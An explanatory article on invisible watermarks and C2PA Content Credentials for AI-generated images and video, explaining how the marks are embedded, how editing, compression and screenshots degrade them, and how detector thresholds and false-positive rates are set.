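# Invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata in AI-generated images and video: how well they survive editing and compression

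## Two ways to mark an AI-generated picture

Provenance marking means putting a sign of origin on a picture, video or sound recording, usually when a program or camera makes it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a technical standard for recording provenance, defines it as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content" (C2PA, 2025).

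Companies that run AI image and video generators use two kinds of mark. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself, too faint for people to notice. C2PA metadata, known publicly as Content Credentials, is a signed record about the picture, stored in the same file. Some large companies now apply both. Google marks its generated images and video with SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The trade publication PPC Land reports that SynthID had been applied to over 100 billion items by May 2026. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

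A mark is useful only if it is still there when someone checks for it. People crop and resize pictures, platforms compress them, and AI editing tools redraw parts of them. How these changes affect a mark depends mainly on where it is in the file.

### What a picture file contains

A digital image is a grid of small coloured squares called pixels. A computer usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so an image 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high consists of 3,145,728 numbers. A video is a series of such grids, called frames, commonly 24 to 60 per second. Because the raw numbers take up a lot of space, formats such as JPEG for images and H.264 for video store an approximation, and opening the file gives numbers close, but not identical, to the originals.

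An image file can store metadata alongside the pixels, such as the date, the camera model, and the name of the program that saved it. An image viewer draws the picture from the pixels alone, so two files can look identical even if only one contains a full history of the image.

A watermark is a pattern in a picture's pixel values. The program that writes it, called an embedder, raises some of the values and lowers others by a step or two across the picture. A detector can later look for the pattern without the original picture. Because the pattern is part of the pixel values, it is copied with them, even when the picture is saved in another format. Current open designs for images carry only 32 to 1,024 bits, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for a description.

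A C2PA record, or manifest, can describe where a picture came from. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers who want to check files automatically, includes a sample result in which the manifest gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second. In its sample result for a detected watermark, the model and time fields are empty. The issuer signs the manifest cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the record or the picture has changed since. A manifest alone does not show that a picture is AI-generated, because camera makers sign ordinary photographs in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do so.

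### One picture from generator to repost

If someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic image of a person walking down a street, the file it returns carries both a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark.

The user posts the picture on a social media platform, which typically resizes and compresses it and writes a new file for other people to view. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tried this with almost the same picture. On 21 September 2026 they made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded the posts again where the platform allowed it. Most of the original signs of origin were gone, except for the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools read. Both tools look for SynthID, so our picture has most likely lost its manifest and kept its watermark. The platform may also show an AI label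 beside the post, but downloaded copies generally don't include it. In the test, only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file.

A second user sees the post and takes a screenshot. The phone saves only the colours on the display as a new file, so the manifest is lost even if the platform had preserved it. The watermark carries over but is altered, because the phone has scaled the picture to fit the screen and the screenshot may cut off its edges.

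The second user then crops out the app's buttons, brightens the picture slightly and posts it on another platform, which compresses it again. The picture still has no manifest. Its watermark has now been through two rounds of compression, at least one resize, a crop and a brightness change, and may or may not be readable. OpenAI lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the things that can degrade its watermark.

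The two marks thus fail differently. C2PA metadata goes all at once: as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, point out, re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or an upload either strips the manifest or invalidates it, because the signed record no longer matches the contents of the file. A watermark wears away by degrees. (It can also help to bring a lost manifest back, if its bits hold the address of a stored copy.)

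### Measuring a watermark

Watermarks degrade gradually, so their durability has to be measured. In the same benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues embedded PixelSeal, an openly available watermark, in 85 test images at several settings and then tried to read it back.

The payload is the string of bits that a watermark carries. PixelSeal's payload is 256 bits long. Another open watermark, WAM, carries 32 bits, enough to give each of about 4.3 billion files its own number. A longer payload is harder to hide and harder to recover. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, describes a three-way trade-off between picture quality, robustness and payload.

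Bit accuracy is the share of a watermark's payload bits that the detector reads correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a bit accuracy of 0.5 means nothing readable is left. A bit accuracy of 0.988 on a 256-bit payload means about three bits are wrong.

Strength is the factor by which the embedder multiplies the hidden signal before adding it to the picture. What a stronger signal costs in picture quality shows up in the PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

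PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the original and marked pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. At 48.3 dB, the typical difference is about one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

The table gives PixelSeal's results at five strengths. Bit accuracy is measured after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting for sharing pictures. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the other figures.

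| Strength | PSNR (dB) | Typical change per number, in steps of 255 | Bit accuracy after JPEG | Wrong bits out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 0.907 | 24 |
| 0.125 | 49.8 | 0.8 | 0.965 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 1.0 | 0.988 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 45.9 | 1.3 | 0.998 | under 1 |
| 0.4 | 40.1 | 2.5 | 0.999 | under 1 |

Doubling the strength doubles every difference, which quadruples the MSE and should lower the PSNR by about 6 dB. The measured drops were close to that, at 5.7 dB from 0.1 to 0.2 and 5.8 dB from 0.2 to 0.4. The first doubling recovers nearly all of the lost bits. The second makes almost no further difference against this kind of compression, but it helps against other edits. Across all 14 edits in the benchmark, it raised the average share of images with every bit correct from 0.59 to 0.77.

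PSNR is an average over the whole picture, and it doesn't capture some things that people see. A faint pattern in a clear sky can be easier to see than a stronger one in foliage. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR mainly to compare versions of their watermark, and rely on human judges to decide whether a mark is invisible.

The last measure, the false-positive rate, is the share of unmarked images that a detector wrongly reports as marked. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a service that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million of them. Making a detector less strict helps it find more damaged watermarks but also makes it flag more unmarked pictures, so a survival figure means little without its false-positive rate.

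### Reading a mark and guessing from appearance

Many programs that promise to detect AI images judge a picture by its appearance instead of looking for a mark. These programs, called AI-detection classifiers, have learned from large numbers of generated and genuine pictures which features tend to go with each. Gowal and colleagues call this task "materially different" from detecting a mark. They argue that classifiers are generally less reliable, and that even a correct answer typically does not show which system made the picture.

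*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains the difference in reliability. The features a classifier relies on can appear by coincidence in human work. A watermark detector looks for a deliberately added pattern, so its designers can often guarantee a limit on how frequently an unmarked picture will match by accident.

In Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate that the company's own classifiers are around 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. For off-the-shelf classifiers, they cite research that found a precision below 70% on difficult test sets. Even at 95% accuracy, many flags can be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are generated and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both generated and genuine pictures, it flags 95 of the generated pictures and 45 of the 900 genuine ones, so about one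 flag in three is wrong. A watermark detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of the 900 genuine pictures.

Classifiers have the advantage of needing no cooperation from the maker of the picture. Someone who runs an open-source generator at home can leave the marks out, and then the picture can be judged only by its appearance. Young and colleagues therefore treat classifiers as a last resort for media that carry no mark. They also warn that people will trust the best classifiers most, so the errors those classifiers still make will be the most damaging.

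### What a missing mark means

A missing mark does not show that a picture is genuine. The picture may come from a generator that adds no marks, or from an older version of one that now does. It may carry a mark that the detector cannot read, or an edit or upload may have removed the mark. OpenAI's checking tool checks only for OpenAI's own signals, and the company tells users not to take "not detected" as proof that a human made the picture.

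Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools and found SynthID in the output of three: Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. Files from six others carried metadata as their only machine-readable sign, and files from the tenth, Luma, had only a visible logo. A screenshot of a picture from any of these seven tools would contain no invisible mark that the researchers' checks could find.

Finding no mark in a picture is stronger evidence that it isn't AI-generated when more generated pictures still have a readable mark. If half the pictures in a collection are generated and three in ten of those still have a readable mark, finding none in a given picture lowers the chance that it is generated only from 50% to about 41%.

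The lack of Content Credentials also does not make a photograph suspect. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, stresses this point. Photographers may withhold the information for privacy, and much equipment cannot record it. A mark is evidence only of a picture's origin, and does not confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited or shown in its proper context.

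### Kinds of evidence on survival

Evidence on how well marks survive comes from four kinds of source. Providers' statements are often the only account of how a closed system such as SynthID works, but providers choose what to disclose. OpenAI, for example, names edits that can damage its watermark but doesn't say how often each one does. Laboratory tests isolate causes by applying one exact edit at a time and counting the watermark bits that survive, but they mostly cover openly available watermarks and edits that the researchers picked. Audits use real platforms. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms and recorded which ones were labeled. A missing label does not prove that the mark is missing, since the platform may have failed to check for it. Individual cases, such as a Washington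 Post test with one AI-generated video (reprinted in the AI Incident Database), can show that a failure happens but not how often.

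## How a watermark is put into an image and read back

Ingemar Cox and colleagues introduced spread-spectrum watermarking for images and other media in the 1990s, long before AI image generators existed. This standard method of hiding a signal in a picture works on frequencies instead of single pixels. A transform such as the discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a block of pixels as a list of coefficients, each giving the amount of one wave pattern in the block, from broad shading to fine texture.

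### A weak pattern and a correlation

The embedder starts from a secret key, which generates a long random series w of +1s and −1s. It multiplies this pattern by a small strength α and adds it to n of the picture's coefficients c:

c′ᵢ = cᵢ + α · wᵢ

The detector generates the same series from the key, multiplies each coefficient it finds by the matching sign, and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ c′ᵢwᵢ = (1/n) Σ cᵢwᵢ + α

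The first term on the right comes from the picture. Its signs are random, so most of it cancels, leaving about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of a coefficient. With σ = 20, n = 10,000 and α = 1, the picture contributes about 0.2 in either direction and the pattern contributes 1. The mark is therefore five times stronger than the picture in the average, even though it is twenty times weaker in any one coefficient. To store a bit, the embedder adds the pattern for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0. A longer payload needs a separate group of coefficients for each bit.

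This design came first because it needs no training data and little computing power, and its designer can work out the odds of an error by hand. It also fits existing file formats. JPEG applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and the US patent *Watermarking of image data using MPEG/JPEG coefficients* describes a scheme that inserts the signal into each block in turn.

JPEG compression can erase a watermark because it divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result, with larger steps for finer detail. If the step is 20, a shift of 1 usually disappears in the rounding. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested DWT-DCT, a classical scheme from an open-source library, and got a bit accuracy of 0.518 after JPEG at quality 75, barely better than guessing. The mark was not especially faint, with a PSNR of 39.3 dB, and a sturdier variant reached a bit accuracy of 0.974 at about the same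 PSNR.

Geometric changes cause a different failure. The average works only if the detector multiplies each coefficient by the sign assigned to it. Cutting three pixels off the left edge of a picture shifts every 8 × 8 block, so the signs no longer line up and the average falls towards zero, although most of the pattern is still there. Designers added features such as a template that lets the detector work out how far someone has turned or scaled the picture, but they had to devise another fix for each new kind of alteration.

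### Training an embedder and a detector together

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, replaced the hand-made rules with two neural networks trained together to embed and read the watermark. They argued that a developer could make the watermark resist a new alteration by retraining the networks instead of devising a new algorithm. Most current post-hoc watermarks, which are added to finished pictures, use this approach. One training step of PixelSeal runs as follows.

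1. The embedder receives an image x and a random payload m of 256 bits. It outputs a residual w, a faint pattern with one number between −1 and 1 for every colour value in the image.
2. The program multiplies the residual by the strength α and adds it to the image: x_w = x + α · w.
3. The program alters the marked image at random, for example by cropping it, rotating it, changing its brightness or compressing it.
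4. The detector receives only the altered image. For each payload bit it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program reads anything above 0.5 as a 1.
5. The program measures how far the result is from the goal and adjusts both networks slightly.

In use, the embedder stops after step 2, and the alterations come from people who edit and share the picture.

The measure in step 5 is the training loss, which Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, write in its common form as a weighted sum:

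L = λ_perc · L_perc + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_msg · L_msg

The first two terms penalise visibility. L_perc is a perceptual loss, in the simplest case the mean squared error between the original and the marked image. L_adv comes from a third network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the others to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The easier it finds the task, the larger the penalty. The message term covers the payload:

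L_msg = −(1/n) Σ [mₖ log m̃ₖ + (1 − mₖ) log(1 − m̃ₖ)]

Here mₖ is the true bit and m̃ₖ is the detector's output for it. If the true bit is 1, the loss for that bit is 0.11 when the output is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The weights λ set the trade-off between keeping the watermark invisible and making its bits readable.

The watermark becomes resistant to an alteration because the program measures the message term after step 3. To adjust the embedder, the program works backwards from the loss through the detector and the alteration, and finds which changes to the residual would have lowered the loss. Putting bits in detail that JPEG removes cannot lower the loss, so training strengthens patterns that survive compression instead. The detector also trains on thousands of cropped and compressed examples and gets better at reading them. Zhu and colleagues also designed their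 networks to depend less on position. The embedder receives a copy of the whole message at every point of the image, and the detector averages its findings over whatever area it gets. One of their models could still recover the message with high accuracy from a crop that kept 3.5% of the image.

JPEG compression is hard to train against because it rounds values. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the backward pass has no gradient with which to adjust the model. Zhu and colleagues trained on imitations of JPEG that delete the coefficients for fine detail, and the resulting models also withstood real JPEG. Souček and colleagues apply real compression in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treat it as if it had changed nothing.

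Training a watermarking network on one alteration does not reliably protect the watermark against another. Gowal and colleagues point out that researchers still don't understand well how a neural network's resistance to one change carries over to others, and that a network may be less resistant to a rotation of a few degrees than to a quarter turn. They also found that the published evaluation of one well-known method included no flips or rotations. A test result is therefore evidence only about the edit tested, at roughly the intensity tested.

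### What goes wrong in training, and PixelSeal's remedy

The visibility and message terms conflict, because a fainter residual is harder to see but also harder for the detector to read. Souček and colleagues report that training often collapses as a result, with the networks either never learning to hide the bits or hiding them too faintly for the detector to read.

They introduce the two goals one after the other. In the first stage, they train the networks on the message term alone at a strength of 1.0, which gives a plainly visible but very durable mark. In the second, they add the discriminator and gradually lower the strength to 0.2. In the last, they fine-tune the networks at that strength. When they skipped the gradual reduction or used the discriminator from the start, bit accuracy stayed at 0.50, and they stopped both runs after 100 rounds without progress.

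Choosing the loss term that limits visibility is a separate difficulty, because mean squared error, like the PSNR calculated from it, ignores where in the picture a change falls. A watermark can therefore score well and still leave waves or blobs in flat areas. PixelSeal drops the perceptual loss and relies on the discriminator, which learns to detect whatever traces the embedder currently leaves. An extra setting, called watermark boosting, amplifies the residual before it reaches the discriminator. Amplifying it by a factor of 2.5 raised the PSNR from 47.0 to 50.1 dB on 100 photographs, but lowered bit accuracy after a combined crop, brightness change and JPEG compression from 0.94 to 0.86.

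The evidence for removing the perceptual loss is weaker than the evidence for the staged schedule. Adding mean squared error back at a weight of 0.1 changed the results very little, but at a weight of 1.0 the networks learned nothing. So a perceptual loss is not harmful in itself, but here it brought little benefit and risked a failed run. Removing the discriminator hurt picture quality more, lowering the PSNR to 44.9 dB.

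A discriminator checks whether an image looks natural, not whether it matches the original. That matters little for a generated picture, because its user never sees an unmarked version, but a photographer would object to even a natural-looking change. PixelSeal therefore also multiplies the residual by a map of the image that allows larger changes along edges and smaller ones in flat areas.

The remaining problem is image size, because the networks work at 256 × 256 pixels and enlarging their residual to fit a big picture can make it visible and harder to read. To imitate the whole process in training, Souček and colleagues shrank the image, computed the residual, enlarged it, added it to the full-size picture, altered the result and shrank it again for the detector. Bit accuracy after the combined edit was 0.94 with this method and 0.68 for a version trained only on small squares, so the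 watermark survives much better when the training resembles the conditions of use.

### Marking a picture during generation

A company that runs its own generator can also build the mark into the generating process. Most work on this concerns latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models start with an array of random numbers and remove noise from it step by step, guided by the user's text. The result is a latent, a compressed numerical version of the picture, which a separate network, the image decoder, turns into pixels. The mark can be added at the start or end of this process.

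Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, build the watermark into the image decoder. They first train an embedder and a detector, as in HiDDeN, then discard the embedder. They choose a fixed 48-bit signature and adjust the decoder until the detector reads that signature in every image the decoder produces. A second loss term keeps these images close to those of the unmodified decoder. The adjustment uses fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one GPU.

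Stable Signature was motivated by open-source software, where users can change the code. Stable Diffusion's public code added a watermark after generation, and anyone could switch it off by disabling a single line. In Stable Signature, the decoder's own parameters produce the watermark, so there is no such line to disable, though a user who has a copy of the unmodified decoder can swap that in. Each adjusted decoder embeds a fixed payload, so a provider that wants to tell its customers apart has to give each of them a separately adjusted decoder. The team made 1,000 of these decoders to test this.

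Two other methods mark the starting noise. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) take the Fourier transform of the noise, another way of rewriting it as waves, and set the values near its centre to a pattern of concentric rings. The generator then runs as usual. The detector runs the diffusion process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then measures how closely the centre of that noise's transform matches the rings. It does not need the user's text prompt. The team chose rings because turning a picture turns its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same after any turn. They found by experiment that this property carries over to the estimated noise, even though the editing happens to the finished picture.

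Tree-Ring mainly detects whether an image has the mark. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites evidence that Tree-Ring's detector has trouble distinguishing different ring patterns, so the method can support only a few distinct keys.

In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) encode a 256-bit payload in the starting noise. Ordinary starting noise follows the normal distribution, so each number is as likely to be positive as negative. Their embedder scrambles the payload with a cipher, which makes its bits look like coin flips, then draws a positive number for each 1 and a negative number for each 0. The resulting numbers still follow the normal distribution. Stable Diffusion starts a 512 × 512 pixel image from 16,384 numbers, enough for 64 copies of the payload. The detector recovers the noise by running the generation process backwards, unscrambles the signs and takes a majority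 vote on each bit. If editing flips 30% of the signs at random, each vote is still correct more than 99.9% of the time.

Yang and colleagues prove that this does not reduce picture quality, in the sense that no efficient test can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones unless it can also break the cipher. The guarantee has a practical gap, because a provider that reuses one key and one payload gives every picture the same arrangement of signs. Gowal and colleagues warn that provably lossless schemes can reduce the variety of the pictures a generator makes, a loss that is very hard to test for.

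| | PixelSeal | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mark enters | Finished pixels | Image decoder | Starting noise | Starting noise |
| Who can apply it | Anyone with the embedder | Whoever can adjust the decoder | Whoever runs the generator | Whoever runs the generator |
| Existing pictures and photographs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payload | 256 bits, new for each picture | 48 bits, fixed for each decoder | Presence, few keys | 256 bits |
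| What reading it requires | Detector network | Detector network | The generator, run backwards | The generator, run backwards, and the key |

Post-hoc marking is the most widely usable method, because a camera maker, a news agency or a company that buys its generator from someone else can apply it to any picture it holds. Marking through the noise suits a company that keeps its model private and checks pictures itself. An outside fact-checker can read the mark only if the company offers a checking service. The families overlap. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), for example, applies post-hoc techniques to the latent to save computing time.

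Supporters of marking during generation also claim that these marks survive better. According to *CLaW* (2026), a mark added afterwards is vulnerable to compression, editing and regeneration because it is external to the generating process. The learned post-hoc marks in this section do not support that claim for compression, since PixelSeal at its default strength keeps 99.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression. The claim is stronger for regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the whole picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested only post-hoc watermarks because the other kind cannot mark existing pictures, so their benchmark does not show which kind survives better.

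### SynthID-Image and why Google marks finished pictures

Google had access to its own generators and could have marked pictures during generation, but Gowal and colleagues explain that it chose a post-hoc design mainly for practical reasons. Google runs many image models and replaces them often. If each model had its own built-in mark, each would need its own detector, and someone who finds a picture online would have to run them all. With a post-hoc mark, a single detector can cover every model, and the payload can identify which one made the picture. Google can also update the watermark, switch it off or license it to another company without changing a generator.

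Speed was another reason for this design. The designers expect detection to run far more often than embedding, because search engines and social networks may check most of the pictures they handle. Running a diffusion model backwards for each check would take a lot of computation. They also aim for embedding to add less than 10% to the time a picture takes to generate.

The cost is some loss of quality, since a post-hoc mark always changes the finished picture. SynthID's training treats this as a limit. Where PixelSeal's loss adds up its goals with weights, Gowal and colleagues look for the embedder f and detector g that make the fewest errors on altered pictures, marked and unmarked, subject to

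d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where d measures the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, and ε is the largest difference they accept. Human judges make the final check. In internal tests, team members see both versions side by side and try to pick the marked one, and the target is a success rate within ten percentage points of chance. Outside raters see one version at a time and look for flaws. Some pictures remain difficult, including logos, pixel art, black-and-white images and slow colour gradients. Leaving nearly uniform images unmarked is one option that the paper describes, which would give a picture from a marked generator no watermark to find.

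SynthID's detector has one output that shows whether a watermark is present and others that give the payload bits. Many watermarks combine these functions. PixelSeal, for example, has no separate presence signal, so a checker has to compare the decoded bits with a payload known in advance. The next section explains how providers turn either kind of output into a verdict.

The threat model, the designers' account of whom they are defending against, has two main attackers. One wants to remove the mark so that a generated picture passes as unmarked. The other wants to forge it, for example to make a genuine and embarrassing photograph look AI-generated. Either might try to steal the detector or a secret key, or train a substitute network to practise on. Gowal and colleagues judge perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks expensive for someone who can only submit pictures to the checking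 service. Several design choices follow from this:

- The embedder makes each mark depend on the picture's content, so that an attacker cannot lift it from one picture and paste it onto another.
- The same text and the same random starting point should give exactly the same marked picture every time, because comparing two differently marked copies would expose the pattern.
- Google can limit how many pictures a user submits for checking per second.

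Google can update the detector at any time, but improvements to the embedder cannot help pictures already in circulation. Protection against regeneration is modest: the designers tested and ensured resistance to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but do not claim the same for powerful ones.

Much about the deployed system is undisclosed, and Souček and colleagues note that details of both Google's and Meta's watermarks are scarce. The published measurements are of SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies that carries 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image. In Google's own comparison with seven openly available watermarks, SynthID-O left the fewest visible flaws and survived alterations best overall. Only Google's partners can obtain SynthID-O to repeat the comparison.

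### Trading visibility against payload and survival

Every design in this section can make only a limited amount of invisible change to an image, which it must divide between payload and durability. PixelSeal illustrates this tradeoff because its user can vary the watermark's strength without retraining. In the earlier table, its average bit accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 75 rose from 0.907 at strength 0.1 to 0.998 at strength 0.2. These averages leave out a good deal that other results from the same compression test show.

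| Strength | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy, hardest image set | Images with at least 167 of 256 bits right | Images with all 256 bits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 0.863 | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.125 | 49.8 | 0.936 | 98.8% | 10.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 0.980 | 100% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 45.9 | 0.996 | 100% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 87.1% |

The right strength depends on what the watermark is for. If a provider embeds the same known payload in all its images, it only needs enough matching bits to rule out chance, here 167 of 256, and strength 0.15 achieves this for every image. If the payload is a serial number that the detector doesn't know in advance and uses to look up a stored C2PA manifest, one wrong bit can lead to the wrong record or to none. Strength 0.15 then fails for about two images in three.

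The errors are also spread unevenly across images. If each bit had the same independent 98.8% chance of surviving at strength 0.15, only about 5% of images would have no errors. The measured share was 31.8%, so some images lose many bits while others lose none. The hardest set was the Kodak photographs, which measure 768 × 512 pixels. That leaves about 1,500 pixels for each of the 256 bits, far fewer than in larger images.

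Payload length affects the result just as directly. ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits, kept 93.4% of them after the same compression, and only 78.9% on the Kodak images, with a PSNR of 44.4 dB. So it changed the pictures more than PixelSeal at strength 0.2 and still lost more of its message. WAM, which carries only 32 bits, read 96.4% of them correctly when the testers cropped each picture to its central quarter, against 82.6% for PixelSeal at strength 0.15. These systems also differ in design, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

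A designer can also use part of the payload to protect the rest. TrustMark, an open watermark from Adobe, embeds 100 bits, of which 61 carry the message and 35 are check bits that let the detector correct errors. At default strength, its TrustMark-P version had nearly the same PSNR as PixelSeal at 0.15 (49.4 against 48.3 dB) and nearly the same bit accuracy after JPEG (0.990 against 0.988), but it recovered the complete message from 97.6% of images, compared with 31.8% for PixelSeal. However, TrustMark's message is less than a quarter as long as PixelSeal's, and the check bits did not help after heavy cropping, when every TrustMark version did no better than guessing.

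## From a detector's score to a verdict

A watermark detector first computes a score, then compares it with a threshold chosen in advance and reports "found" or "not found". PixelSeal's score is the number of payload bits that match. SynthID's presence output is one number for the whole picture, and Tree-Ring's score is the distance between the recovered noise and the expected rings.

Gowal and colleagues set SynthID's threshold after training. They pick a false-positive rate and look for the cut-off that produces it on sample pictures.

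Choosing a threshold sometimes requires a judgement that statistics cannot settle. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced WAM, whose detector rates every pixel for whether it carries the mark. The picture's score is the share of pixels rated as marked, and the user decides what share is enough to count the watermark as found. If an artist uses AI to replace a tenth of a photograph, the score is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 gives "found" and a threshold of 0.5 gives "not found". Sander and colleagues note that a positive answer may be unfair to the artist, but that a detector that ignores small marked areas lets people hide a generated picture by pasting it into an unmarked one.

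### The odds of a chance match

A checker who knows which payload to expect can calculate how often an unmarked picture would pass. A detector such as PixelSeal's returns a full string of bits for any picture, marked or not. Suppose that for an unmarked picture each bit behaves like an independent toss of a fair coin. Then all 2ⁿ strings of n bits are equally likely, and C(n, i) of them agree with the expected payload in exactly i places, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of n. The chance that an unmarked picture matches in at least k places is therefore

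P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n

A four-bit payload has 16 possible strings. One matches the expected string in all four bits and four match in exactly three, so a rule that requires at least three matches would label 5 of every 16 unmarked pictures as watermarked.

Kazempourradi and colleagues use the smallest k that brings this chance down to one in a million. At that rate, the billion unmarked pictures in the earlier example would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of a million.

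A 16-bit payload can't meet a false-positive limit of one in a million, because an unmarked picture matches all 16 bits by chance once in 65,536 times. For a 32-bit payload, at least 30 bits must match. Of the roughly 4.29 billion possible strings, one matches completely, 32 miss one bit and 496 miss two, so an unmarked picture passes once in 8.1 million times. Accepting a third error adds 4,960 strings and raises the chance to one in 780,000, which is just too high. For a 256-bit payload, at least 167 bits must match. An unmarked picture reaches that threshold with probability 6.22 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ for a threshold of 166.

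| Payload | Watermark | Bits that must match | Share of the payload | Chance that an unmarked picture passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Some audio watermarks | No threshold is enough | – | 1 in 65,536 at best |
| 32 bits | WAM | 30 | 94% | 1 in 8.1 million |
| 100 bits | TrustMark | 74 | 74% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 256 bits | PixelSeal | 167 | 65% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1,024 bits | ChunkySeal | 589 | 58% | 1 in 1.2 million |

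A long payload can pass with a larger share of its bits wrong. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' JPEG test, 2.4% of the WAM images failed their threshold and none of the PixelSeal images at strength 0.15 did, although WAM read a slightly larger share of its bits correctly. The threshold allows WAM only two wrong bits and PixelSeal 89.

If the checker compares an image against a list of possible payloads, each comparison is another opportunity for a chance match, so the false-positive rate is roughly the single-payload rate multiplied by the length of the list. Fernandez and colleagues give each customer's image decoder its own 48-bit signature. To keep the overall false-positive rate at one in a million, they require 41 matching bits when checking one signature and 44 when checking a thousand. They estimate that with 100,000 customers they could name the right one for 98% of unedited pictures,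 but for only 40% after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression. With the longer 256-bit payload, searching a million stored payloads raises the requirement only from 167 matching bits to 184.

### One picture after three alterations

In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated five pictures with the open model SDXL and watermarked them with PixelSeal. They read each watermark again after JPEG compression at quality 50 and, separately, after adding heavy random noise. The first three rows of the table follow one of these pictures. The last row shows a hypothetical heavier edit that leaves 140 correct bits.

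The table uses two thresholds. The first, from Nemecek and colleagues, is 148 bits, the smallest number that keeps the calculated false-positive rate below 1% (it gives 0.7%). The second is the one-in-a-million threshold of 167 bits. The three-way detector returns "uncertain" for scores between the two.

| Copy | Matching bits | Bit accuracy | Chance that an unmarked picture matches as well | Yes or no, at 148 | Yes or no, at 167 | Three-way |
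|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 256 | 1.00 | Under 1 in 10⁷⁷ | Found | Found | Found |
| JPEG | 248 | 0.97 | Under 1 in 10⁶² | Found | Found | Found |
| Heavy noise | 157 | 0.61 | 1 in 5,700 | Found | Not found | Uncertain |
| Heavier edit | 140 | 0.55 | 1 in 13 | Not found | Not found | Not found |

For the noisy copy, the yes-or-no answer depends entirely on the threshold, which the person reading the answer usually doesn't know. The answer also doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. Another of the five pictures kept exactly 167 bits after the noise, so one more wrong bit would have made it "not found" at the stricter threshold. It gets the same "found" as the JPEG copy, which had 81 bits to spare. The noisy copy and the heavily edited one both get "not found" at that threshold, although chance would produce the first result once in 5,700 unmarked pictures and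 the second once in 13.

A numerical score keeps this information, but it is hard to interpret without the payload length. An accuracy of 0.61 is strong evidence of a watermark for a 256-bit payload, even though it looks barely better than guessing. For a 32-bit payload, 20 correct bits is a slightly higher share, but about one unmarked picture in nine would reach it. Only tests on edited pictures can show whether the score also falls steadily as editing increases.

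The two thresholds in the table give a crude "uncertain" band, because they control only the error of flagging unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that also limits the opposite error. They compare a picture's score with the scores of two reference sets, one of unmarked pictures and one of marked pictures. Each comparison gives a p-value, the share of the reference set that scores at least as extremely:

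- If almost no unmarked pictures score as high, the detector can answer "found".
- If almost no marked pictures score as low, it can answer "not found".
- If the score would be ordinary in either set, it abstains.

The designers can set the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error, and the detector abstains as often as needed to stay within both limits. The method doesn't assume that the bits behave like coin tosses, but it needs many reference pictures, because n pictures can't establish a probability below 1 in n + 1. A false-positive rate of one in a million would require about a million unmarked pictures.

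### What "confidence" can mean

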